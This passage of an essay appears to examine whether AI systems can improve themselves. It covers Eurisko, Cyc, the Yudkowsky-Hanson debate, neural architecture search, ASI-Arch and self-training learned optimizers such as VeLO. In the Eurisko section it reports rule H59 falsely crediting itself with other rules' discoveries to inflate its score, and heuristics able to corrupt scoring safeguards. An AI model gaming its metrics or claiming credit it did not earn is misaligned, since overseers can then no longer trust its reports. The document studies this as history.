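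The control code, which chose topics, tasks and rules, mattered most for self-improvement. Lenat had represented it as concepts inside the program so that Eurisko could revise it, but every attempt to do so caused bugs. He attributes this to the program's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on".

Lenat had put the control code into a form that Eurisko could read and edit, but the edits still failed, which counts against the view that representation was the whole problem. He does not give the size of the pieces, so he may not have divided the code finely enough. But he attributes the failure to the program's lack of knowledge, which is closer to the view he acted on later. Although Lenat had designed the top level of Eurisko to be changeable, in practice it behaved like a fixed improver.

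### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first could not see what made the rule so good. They watched it closely and found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko raised the Worth of rules credited with discoveries, so H59's score went up although it had discovered nothing.

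Lenat had difficulty stopping the heuristics from corrupting the scores, because they had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This meant that no heuristic could improve that code either.

Another rule, which came out of an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", was to delete every heuristic that Eurisko had written. Eurisko had written this rule too, and happened to delete it early on, which solved the problem.

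H59 also makes it harder to measure Eurisko's progress by its own scores. The highest Worth among its rules would have risen rapidly while the program got no better at finding useful ones. In the fleet contest, simulated battles gave Eurisko a separate check on its designs. It had no equally direct check on a heuristic's quality, since testing one could mean creating and testing a dozen new concepts. Lenat's morning reviews filled part of that gap.

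### Discoveries that the program could not use again

Haase accepted the representation explanation but thought it was incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he pointed out that AM's first definition of multiplication was one step from its starting concepts, and its operation for finding divisors was five steps away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers, because every later round could then build on them.

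In a second paper with the same main title, Haase (1987) calls the requirement behind this *closure*, meaning that the concepts a program forms must be usable as inputs to the process that formed them. Without closure, the program can only combine the concepts it started with. If it combines 100 concepts in pairs, for example, it runs out after 10,000 combinations. With closure, the program can also combine its results, so the possibilities multiply with every cycle and it needs heuristics to choose among them.

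Many of AM's rules met this requirement. One was that if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM should define the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, defined the set of those pairs, and looked at which numbers had factorisations in it, which led to the prime numbers. Another rule restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM applied it to addition and the primes, and this led to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Both rules produced ordinary concepts and operations, so AM could apply either rule to the results.

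The rule that gave AM its numbers did not meet the requirement. This rule, CANONIZE, took two tests for comparing pairs of objects, one looser than the other. It looked for a function f that would turn the loose test into the strict one:

loose(x, y) holds exactly when strict(f(x), f(y)) holds

AM applied this to the concepts "same size" and "equal". The lists (a, b, c) and (p, q, r) are the same size but not equal. If f replaces every element with the symbol T, both lists become (T, T, T). After this replacement, two lists are equal exactly when they are the same size. Lenat named the resulting strings of Ts "numbers", and all of AM's more significant discoveries came from studying them.

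AM used CANONIZE only for this step, and Haase argues that it could not have used it again. The rule's code recognised only a handful of ways in which lists can differ, such as the order of their elements or the presence of extra ones. A string of identical Ts has almost no structure of that kind, because CANONIZE removed it when producing the string. The rule's definition is much more general than its code. For example, if the loose test is "leaves the same remainder when divided by 3" and the strict test is again "equal", then f is the function that takes a number to its remainder, and the rule as defined should lead from ordinary numbers to modular arithmetic.

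CANONIZE also left later rounds without useful information. "Same size" puts every list in exactly one group. CANONIZE used this fact but never recorded it, and no other heuristic could look for further groupings of the same kind. A person reading the output could see that (T, T, T) stood for every list of three things, but Haase notes that Lenat supplied this connection himself when he chose the name.

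### Cyrano's attempt to close the cycle

Haase had talked with Lenat, spent some hours using Eurisko and written a prototype of his own program, Cyrano, that stayed close to Lenat's designs. The prototype reproduced about half the performance Lenat had reported for AM. Haase then started on a new version that would satisfy the closure requirement by design. The new version represented every concept as a type in a single network, ordered from general to specific, so anything it created had the same form as what it started with.

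Cyrano replaced CANONIZE with a rule that produced the groups themselves. Given the relation "same size", the rule turned a five-element list, for example, into the class of all five-element lists. Operations on lists would carry over to the classes. Joining a two-element list to a three-element list gives a five-element list, so joining lists becomes adding numbers. Because the classes were ordinary types, the rule could in principle apply to them too.

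It was still unknown whether this would take a program further. Haase wrote that the new rule would find structure among its own results "when CYRANO makes sufficient progress". He also said the program had not advanced far enough to give any insight into how to discard unpromising groupings. Closure makes this problem worse because a closed cycle produces many more candidates.

Haase makes a strong case about one step in AM but a weaker one about Eurisko. CANONIZE was AM's rule, and Haase gives no equally detailed example of a dead end in Eurisko. Eurisko's heuristics could operate on heuristics, including those it had written, so in that area its outputs could serve as inputs. The variants it made of H13 had the right form for this, but few of them were any good.

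Haase thought that closure alone would not be enough, because a program's heuristics would become less effective as its vocabulary grew, and the program would have to revise them. His first priority, however, was a basic design that guaranteed the next round would always have something to work on, whereas Lenat had relied on rules about rules to repair the fit between concepts and heuristics as the program ran.

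### Whether the papers described the program

These explanations assume that Lenat's papers describe what his programs did. The computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned this for AM in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They complained that much research in artificial intelligence relied on large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear, and used AM as their example. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In a 1990 reprint, they explain why this is a problem for the field in general. The written theory may not match the program in detail, yet readers accept it because the program exists and works, so nobody examines the theory in other ways.

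Lenat agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's moral and wished they had chosen someone else's program. He conceded that AM's code often combined several of the rules in his thesis into one large block, so the program had about 150 rules rather than the 243 listed in the thesis. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described, and said that a fundamental source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs. Lenat and Brown's article, which followed Ritchie and Hanna's in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, answers the complaint about unclear theory by offering the representation explanation as a theory.

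But a theory devised after the results still needs testing, as Lenat had acknowledged a year earlier. He listed conditions for automated discovery, including a barely explored subject and a language suited to it, and used the list to explain why his programs had succeeded and failed. He called the argument "admittedly circular", because he had derived the conditions from those same successes and failures, and said that only future work with Eurisko could test them.

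Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thought AM succeeded as a demonstration but was a methodological failure for the field, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it worked and where it failed. Haase, who was more generous, thought artificial intelligence researchers rarely returned to a program's failures as Lenat had, and suggested that Ritchie and Hanna were theorists criticising an experimentalist.

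Lenat built Eurisko to correct AM's faults, which is more than most researchers did. But he changed the language, the heuristics and the subjects together, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. Haase's prototype is the closest thing to an independent check on AM, but it reproduced only half of AM's performance. This result is hard to interpret because the gap could be due to details that Lenat left out of his papers or to work that Haase had not yet done.

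### Missing knowledge and the turn to Cyc

Lenat based his next project, Cyc, on a different diagnosis. According to the entry on Eurisko at the web forum LessWrong, he began Cyc because AM and Eurisko were both severely limited by the need for someone to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject. The entry describes Cyc as a database of millions of common-sense facts and concepts, with a program that draws inferences from them. Lenat originally intended it to supply Eurisko with general knowledge. Cyc began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, according to the biography in Lenat (2018), *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer*.

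The 1983 paper already contains evidence for this view. Lenat had to describe the fleet game by hand before Eurisko could design anything for it. Eurisko also tried to model its users so that it could adapt its explanations to them. It learned very little, which did not surprise Lenat because the program had no deep model of how people use computers. He also blamed the failed edits to the control code on gaps in the program's understanding of programming.

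A lack of knowledge explains well why it took effort to move Eurisko to a new subject, but it explains less well why the results were disappointing in a subject Eurisko had already started to explore. Ignorance of real ships had helped Eurisko in the fleet contest. In elementary mathematics, it found no powerful new heuristics although it began with a well-prepared stock of concepts and rules, and common-sense facts about the world would not obviously have helped.

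An obvious test would have been to connect Eurisko to Cyc once Cyc was large enough and see whether the discoveries resumed. The LessWrong entry mentions no such attempt, though it speculates that Lenat may have kept Eurisko's code for that purpose.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Eurisko

Eurisko came up again in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as a genuine self-improving program that stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search space, so access to its own heuristics helped it little.

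Hanson preferred Lenat's lesson, which was that researchers overrate the architecture of AI systems and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, building a large store of knowledge by hand, as Cyc's developers were doing, was a reasonable next step.

The disagreement matters because the two readings suggest different kinds of growth. If Eurisko lacked insight, a better design might supply it, and one group could then pull far ahead. If it lacked content, progress would depend on slowly accumulating knowledge, which many groups can share.

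Some of the record fits Yudkowsky's reading. In the H13 experiment, self-revision made the search less wasteful without making it more inventive. The failed edits to the control code fit either reading, since "mastery of programming" could mean knowing more facts about programs or having a better way of thinking about them. To test which reading was right, someone would have had to give the same design much more knowledge, or give a better design the same knowledge. Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the argument in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play.

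### Which obstacle was it?

If we take G to be the ability to produce useful heuristics, the structural obstacle in the representation explanation is diminishing returns. As definitions get longer, a smaller share of changes works, and each round adds less than the one before. Results recovered when Lenat redesigned the language, so the limit was in the improver rather than in the supply of good heuristics. To keep amplifying itself, Eurisko would have had to redesign the language repeatedly without him. It defined some new slots itself, but nobody established whether it did so fast enough.

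A failure of closure is also a structural obstacle, but it is more abrupt than a gradual decline in returns. A particular line of improvement ends when it produces a result the improver cannot work on. H59 illustrates another structural problem, where the program's measure of a good rule no longer matches the rule's actual usefulness. Selecting the highest-scoring rules may then make the next round worse.

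A lack of knowledge can be an obstacle in two ways. If Eurisko knew too little about programming to improve its control code, it was below the takeoff point, which is a structural obstacle. If it could have become much better at writing heuristics but still needed someone to type in the facts about each new subject, that would be a correlation obstacle, because the gain in G would not have raised its ability elsewhere. There is no record of G rising far enough to test the second possibility.

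Lenat's departure for Cyc fits Chalmers's remaining category, manifestation obstacles. Eurisko may still have had some capacity to improve in 1984, but Lenat was no longer running it overnight.

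## Did automated machine learning improve its own search?

Eurisko used its rules to revise those same rules. Most researchers who automated AI design in the 2010s used a simpler arrangement, in which one program searches for a different kind of program. The best-known example is neural architecture search. A neural network's *architecture* is how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Experts had designed architectures largely by trial and error, and the new software automated that process.

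### A network that proposes networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a neural network, the *controller*, to design other networks. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

The controller wrote a plan one choice at a time. For each layer, it picked the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. Each choice depended on the ones before it. The system then built the network, trained it on 45,000 photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. That accuracy became the controller's reward R, and a standard learning rule called REINFORCE adjusted the controller:

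change in controller ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(plan)

Here b is a running average of earlier results, and P(plan) is the probability the controller gave to the plan it wrote. When a network beats the average, R − b is positive and the controller becomes more likely to repeat those choices. A network below the average has the opposite effect.

The system trained 12,800 network designs, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took the 800 GPUs two weeks, or about 11,200 GPU-days.

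The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which cut the error to 3.65%. The closest human design, a version of the DenseNet network, had an error of 3.74%, and a refined version had 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also shaped the result by starting the controller on six-layer networks and adding two layers every 1,600 designs. For the 39-layer network, they fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image, and had the controller plan in blocks of three layers to keep the search manageable. The error was higher when the controller also chose how far each filter moved at every step (6.01%) than when Zoph and Le fixed that distance (5.50%).

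Zoph and Le also used the method on text. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection for testing language models, the controller designed a *recurrent cell*, the unit a network applies repeatedly as it reads a sequence. The search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the controller could try 15,000 of them. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, about 3.6 better than any earlier model in their comparison. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything else, the system's score on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, rose by 0.5 points.

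### Making the search cheaper

Few groups had the computing power to repeat this work, which took 11,200 GPU-days per paper, and searching on larger sets of images would have taken far more. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) avoided the problem by searching for small building blocks, called cells, instead of a whole network. The controller designed two cells on CIFAR-10, and the researchers stacked many copies of them to make NASNet, a network for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand classes. NASNet classified 82.7% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly and needed 28% less computation than the best earlier network.

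This was useful transfer, since the cells worked on images they had not been designed for. But both tasks were image recognition, and people decided how many cells to stack and in what order.

The search still took 2,000 GPU-days, mainly because every candidate was trained from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced a system called ENAS, with a reported search time of half a GPU-day. ENAS treats each candidate as a path through one large graph. Candidates that use the same operation at the same place in the graph share its trained weights, so the system can score a new candidate without training it separately.

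The computation needed for the search fell 4,000-fold within about a year because researchers thought of a better way to score candidates. The networks that earlier searches had produced played no part in this improvement.

### Where the loop is open

The controller improves during a run because it learns from the rewards for its earlier proposals. But people wrote its learning rule, its reward and its set of choices, and the search doesn't change them. The NASNet controller also started from small random weights, so it didn't build on what the 2016 controller had learned.

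The image classifiers could not have helped with the search, but the recurrent cell might have. Zoph and Le's controller was itself a recurrent network, built from a standard cell, the LSTM, and its search had just found a cell that did better than the LSTM on text. They could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and run the search again. The controller in the NASNet paper was still an LSTM, now with one layer of 100 units. The researchers had switched from REINFORCE to another published learning rule because it was faster and more stable.

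Using the search to improve its own controller might have gained very little. The controller was tiny, and nearly all the computing went into training the candidates, so a somewhat better controller would have saved only the computing spent on candidates it no longer needed to try. Nobody seems to have measured how many candidates it could have skipped.

### Tests against random choice

If the controller contributes much, its designs should be clearly better than designs picked at random from the same search space. Zoph and Le tested this on Penn Treebank, and their controller beat random search. Many later papers made only a token comparison. The ENAS researchers, for example, compared their result with a single random architecture.

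Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer test. They compared two versions of it with DARTS, a leading method that adjusts the architecture gradually by the same kind of calculation that trains a network's weights. The first version picked designs at random, trained them all briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated. It evaluated more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. The second also picked designs at random but scored them with shared weights.

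| Method on CIFAR-10 | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

In Li and Talwalkar's experiments on Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS. A second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5, so the two runs differed by more than the two methods did. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on architecture search and found none that could be reproduced exactly, because each lacked code, random seeds or details of the tuning.

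Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline, designs picked at random. For each of eight search methods and five sets of images, they trained eight designs the method had found and eight random ones from the same space. The improvement, as a percentage of the random designs' accuracy, ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%, and the search did worse than random picking in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

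To find out why, they trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses. The designs averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ranging from 96.18% to 97.56%. Using a deliberately poor set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Training mattered much more, as standard tricks such as longer training and altered copies of the images added over three points, compared with 0.69 for the best search method in the main comparison.

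The designs in that space look similar when compared by accuracy, which ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, but the worst design made about 57% more errors than the best (3.82% against 2.44%). A search that reliably found the best designs would therefore have been useful, but the methods in the comparison did not. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different seeds, the two rankings agreed only moderately.

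*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared ten runs of each search method with ten random designs. On Penn Treebank, the random designs averaged a perplexity of 60.13, ENAS 59.88, DARTS 60.61 and NAO 61.99. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a point.

"Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search" attributes the weak results of these searches partly to weight sharing, a shortcut in which candidate networks reuse the same weights instead of each being trained separately. The researchers shrank the language search space to 32 designs and trained each one ten times to find the true ranking, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then compared this ranking with the one produced by shared weights, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The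 score was −0.004 for language networks and 0.195 for image networks. Weight sharing reduced the computing time the search needed, but it also removed most of the information the search relied on to identify better designs.

The three studies suggest that people had done much of the work before any search began. Researchers built the search spaces from operations and connections that years of manual research had shown to be effective, so almost any design in them was good. The search could improve performance only by the difference between a typical design and the best one. Lenat's starting heuristics gave Eurisko a similar advantage, although nobody measured its size.

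### What defenders replied

Yu and colleagues found that on image networks, search methods trained without weight sharing beat random choice by a significant margin. Their criticism applies mainly to architecture search with weight sharing, which takes less compute and was the only version most researchers had the resources to run.

*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) defended weight sharing, the version of search that needs less computation. It reports that TuNAS, a carefully tuned system with shared weights, did significantly better than random search on ImageNet. The advantage grew in two new kinds of search space, and the same algorithm also worked for detecting objects in images. This fits fairly well with the critics' explanation that random choice is hard to beat when a space contains few bad designs. A method that learns can improve more on random choice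 when the space is less carefully prepared.

*To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found less benefit from weight sharing, which helped inconsistently across several search spaces and, on average, only a little. In one space, a search that used it had only a 61% chance of beating random search on the same time budget. An evolutionary search without shared weights was more reliable. TuNAS may have done better because it was carefully implemented, in which case its result partly reflects the skill of the people who tuned it.

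### Evolving the learning algorithm itself

If a good search space contains so much human knowledge, an obvious experiment is to remove that knowledge. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search over whole learning algorithms, written as short programs of basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made layers or filters. The search began with empty programs, altered them at random, tested them on small learning tasks and kept those that did best.

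For the first tasks, the researchers used networks with random weights as "teachers" to label the data. Evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For the next tasks, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and allowed a wider choice of operations. Each task was to tell two of the ten classes apart.

The researchers also started some searches from an existing algorithm to see how evolution would adapt it. When the task called for protection against memorising the data, the programs evolved something like *dropout*, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. On tasks that called for fast learning, they evolved to take smaller steps as training went on. Researchers already used both techniques, but the search rediscovered them from much simpler parts.

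Nearly all programs in such a space do nothing useful, so random picks would rarely find a working algorithm. The evolutionary search therefore contributed far more than search did in the DARTS space, though on much smaller problems. People still supplied the operations, the tasks and the measure of success.

AutoML-Zero came closer than NASNet to improving its own search, because it produced learning algorithms, which can themselves be used to improve a system. But the evolved algorithms learned to classify data, and the search for new ones still relied on random mutation and selection. For the system to improve its own search, someone would have had to use an evolved algorithm to train the part that did the searching. Researchers tried something similar with learned optimizers.

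### Language models as designers

By 2025, researchers were using language models as the controller, since these are trained on the literature on network design and can write a design as ordinary code. Some still limited the controller to predefined components, as earlier systems had. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), for example, a small language model suggests many varied designs from such components, and a larger one, under the same limit, refines them once a candidate passes a set score.

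*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has the language model define the search space as well. The model first designs a complete network for the task, then marks some parts as slots and suggests interchangeable modules for each. A conventional algorithm searches the possible combinations. Asking the model for more designs brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and the conventional search then improved on the results. The researchers also ran a control that earlier work had lacked, and found that most of the gain came from the architecture rather than from how the language model chose to train it.

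Here the quality of the search space comes from a language model rather than from human experts, as it did in 2019, although the model learned what it knows from human research. All five models the researchers tried could design a usable first network, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to build a usable search space. A better language model can therefore improve the system that does the searching, which a better image classifier could not.

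### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

The most widely discussed of these systems is ASI-Arch. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to *linear attention*. Most language models compare every word in a text with every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by humans.

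ASI-Arch works in a cycle, like AlphaEvolve and other systems in which a language model proposes programs and a test selects among them. One agent reads summaries of earlier experiments, proposes a change and writes the code. Another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result and stores the findings for the next round. The agents can also look up about 150 notes that the researchers prepared from some 100 papers. The score for each design combines its training loss, its benchmark results and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

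The system ran 1,773 experiments on very small networks, and 1,350 of them produced designs that beat DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 designs at a larger size and counted 105 as better than existing ones. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the best of the five scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points above it.

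These margins are small and the evidence for them is limited. Each large model has only one score per benchmark, with no measure of how scores vary across repeated training runs, although the 2019 tests had shown how much the random seed can affect results. On one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, DeltaNet and a later human-designed version of it differ by 6.6 points, which is enough to move the overall average by almost half a point. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search but only 0.29 on six new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory, which is a drawback in a field that aims for efficiency.

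The first version of the paper presented ASI-Arch as artificial superintelligence for AI research and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery. The current abstract makes neither claim. Some readers suspected that the winning designs were just the luckiest of many similar ones. The retests at larger sizes partly address this concern, but other groups do not seem to have published a replication. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs for architecture, so it is not an independent check.

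Xu and colleagues reran the system with a newer language model, collecting 120 results per run. Two runs reached best scores of 2.52 and 2.43. When they replaced the notes prepared by people with notes compiled by another AI system, the best score was 2.55. The gap between 2.55 and 2.52 is smaller than the gap between the two ordinary runs, so preparing the notes may not need much human effort, though people wrote the papers behind them.

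They also asked a language model to trace where the ideas in each design came from. It attributed 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the best 105 designs, the share from experiments rose to 44.8% and the share from invention fell to 6.6%. A language model's judgement of originality is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that feedback from earlier rounds helped. Rules drawn from the best designs also improved three other families of network, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

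None of this shows that the search itself improved. The paper emphasises that the number of successful designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. A search that never improved would produce the same line, because it would keep beating a fixed baseline at the same rate. If the system had been improving its own ability to discover architectures, the line should have curved upwards. Its designs did continue to improve on the raw measures, but a good search method would achieve that without changing, by building on its best results so far.

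More recent work has used far fewer trials. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a search that tested 63 candidates. The best one adds a second, simpler memory to an existing design. The simpler memory learns from each prediction error first, and the main memory then learns from the remaining error. After retraining this design and three strong human designs at about 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers concluded that theirs was better than all three, though they were evaluating their own system.

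In architecture search, the designer and the design are now both language models. A better architecture could therefore be used to build a better language model, which could then run a better search. This was not possible in 2016. ASI-Arch did not use its results this way. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ran the original search, which produced small experimental networks that could not have replaced them. Later runs used newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek that did not come from the search's discoveries.

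## What happens when a learned optimizer is used to train itself?

An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. It can itself be a small neural network with weights that need training. The image classifiers that architecture search produced could not take part in the search, but a good optimizer might train a better one, which could then train its own successor. Researchers at Google tested this idea between 2020 and 2022.

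### Inner and outer training

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. For each weight w, the program calculates the gradient g, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The optimizer then decides how far to move the weight. Gradient descent, the simplest method, moves each weight against its gradient:

w(t+1) = w(t) − α × g(t)

The learning rate α sets the step size, and people usually choose it by trying several values. Adam, the classic hand-designed optimizer, also scales the steps using running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares.

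A *learned optimizer* replaces this formula with a small network U, which has weights of its own, written θ:

w(t+1) = w(t) − U(g(t), other inputs; θ)

The other inputs can include the loss and running averages like Adam's. The same U handles every weight, so it works for networks of any size. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) used a version that produces two numbers for each weight, a and b, and changes the weight by eᵃ × b. The sign of b sets the direction, and a can make the step very large or very small.

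*Inner training* is the use of U on a task, such as teaching a network to recognise handwritten digits. *Outer training* adjusts θ so that inner training works better. The outer loss L(θ) measures how well networks do when U trains them, averaged over many tasks. Calculating its gradient directly would mean tracing the effect of θ through thousands of inner steps, which tends to give unstable results. Researchers often estimate it instead. They nudge θ by a small random amount ε, first one way and then the other, run inner training with both versions and compare the losses:

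estimated gradient = ε × (L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)) / 2σ²

Here σ is the typical size of a nudge, and the program averages the estimate over many nudges. An outer optimizer V then updates θ:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − V(estimated gradient)

V is normally a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam, so the improver is fixed. In self-training, V is also a learned optimizer. The loop then meets Haase's closure condition, because the optimizer it produces can serve as its next improver.

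### Ten optimizers that trained one another

In 2020, Metz and colleagues used Adam to train an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. They then froze it and used it in place of Adam to train new optimizers from random weights. It did about as well as Adam for the first 10,000 updates to the new optimizers, which was also the length of the training runs it had learned from, but results got worse after that. They did not go on to use the new optimizers to train others.

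In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam from the process altogether. They started with ten optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. Each optimizer trained small networks on tasks such as image classification and language modelling, and another member of the population used the results to update that optimizer's weights.

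A form of evolution called *population-based training* determined which optimizers trained which. About every three hours, the program picked two optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a new trainer at random from the population. One time in ten, it also changed the number of inner steps between outer updates, choosing from 200, 300, 400 and 800.

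The run lasted ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. At first, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, making the loss grow. After several days, they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. By then, these better optimizers were training the population, and progress sped up. In the end, they outperformed Adam even when Metz and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

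This comes closer to a self-amplifying capacity than anything in Eurisko or architecture search, because better optimizers produced further improvements faster. But Metz and colleagues don't say how large the speed-up was, so we can't tell whether the gains were proportionate in Chalmers's sense. They also don't describe a plateau, only the level the optimizers had reached when the run ended. The curve would have had to flatten eventually, since the loss on most tasks cannot fall below some minimum.

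The experiment also had no control in which the trainers stayed fixed. Metz and colleagues could, for example, have frozen the trainers on the fifth day and let everything else continue. Learning curves often start slowly and then steepen even when the trainers do not improve, so the steepening alone does not show how much the better trainers contributed. They probably contributed a good deal, because a population trained only by random optimizers would have had little except selection to improve it.

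The tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so they give little evidence of how the optimizers would perform on unfamiliar tasks. People chose the tasks, the optimizers' structure and the selection procedure, and the loop changed none of these.

### VeLO's range

The group's next optimizer was much larger in scale. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports about 4,000 TPU-months of outer training, with between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for about four weeks. In VeLO, one network takes summary statistics for each block of weights and generates the weights of a second, tiny network, which updates the individual weights in that block. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

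The main test was a set of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO beat every hand-designed optimizer on every task when Metz and colleagues tuned only the learning rates of the other optimizers. Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14% of them. Metz and colleagues also ran NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, 1,000 times on each task with different settings. A single run of VeLO still did better on more than 85% of the tasks.

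VeLO also did well on some tasks that were less like those it was trained on. On five of six larger tasks from the industry consortium MLCommons, it matched or beat the best of 20 tuned runs of Adam. It also trained an object detector better than the usual method did, although its own training had not included object detection. Metz and colleagues describe VeLO as needing no tuning, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) notes that users must specify in advance how many steps the run will last.

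VeLO's advantage disappeared on models above about 500 million parameters. It fell behind tuned Adam on a 650-million-parameter image model. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even with four times as much data per step. Only a few of the tasks VeLO was trained on had used models with at least about 25 million parameters.

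Long runs caused similar trouble. VeLO was trained mostly on runs of up to 20,000 steps, followed by some of up to 200,000. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave better results than 184,000 with the usual optimizer. At 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than the usual optimizer and worse than it had in shorter runs. VeLO also did poorly at reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards; in one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

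### VeLO as its own trainer

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO as the outer optimizer for training learned optimizers, from very small ones to a copy of VeLO itself. They compared this with self-hosting compilers, which translate their own source code into a form a machine can run.

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimizers, each for one image task | Matched or beat tuned Adam in seven of eight tests, diverged in the other |
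| A small optimizer for four image tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
| An optimizer with VeLO's structure, for the same four tasks | Diverged at first; more stable with four times as much data per step, but behind tuned Adam |
| An optimizer with the simpler 2020 structure, for the full range of tasks | Kept improving during a three-day run |
| An optimizer with VeLO's structure, for the full range of tasks | Improved early on, then diverged after about 500 steps |

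The optimizer with the 2020 structure, which VeLO trained, improved until it matched tuned Adam on more than half of its tasks, then stopped improving. VeLO had beaten tuned Adam on all 83 of its main test tasks, so it had produced an optimizer weaker than itself. In Chalmers's terms, its G′ appeared to be lower than its G, which would put it below the takeoff point. Cost prevented Metz and colleagues from studying the largest cases carefully, so better settings might have improved the result. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer was too unlike VeLO's other tasks and learned optimizers tended to become unstable.

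The 2021 population of learned optimizers was trained without Adam, but under conditions that were easier in some ways. Those optimizers had a simpler architecture, and selection could remove any that diverged. They also changed along with the optimizers they were training, while VeLO stayed frozen. Running the population method with VeLO's architecture would help show which of these differences mattered.

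### Larger models and longer runs

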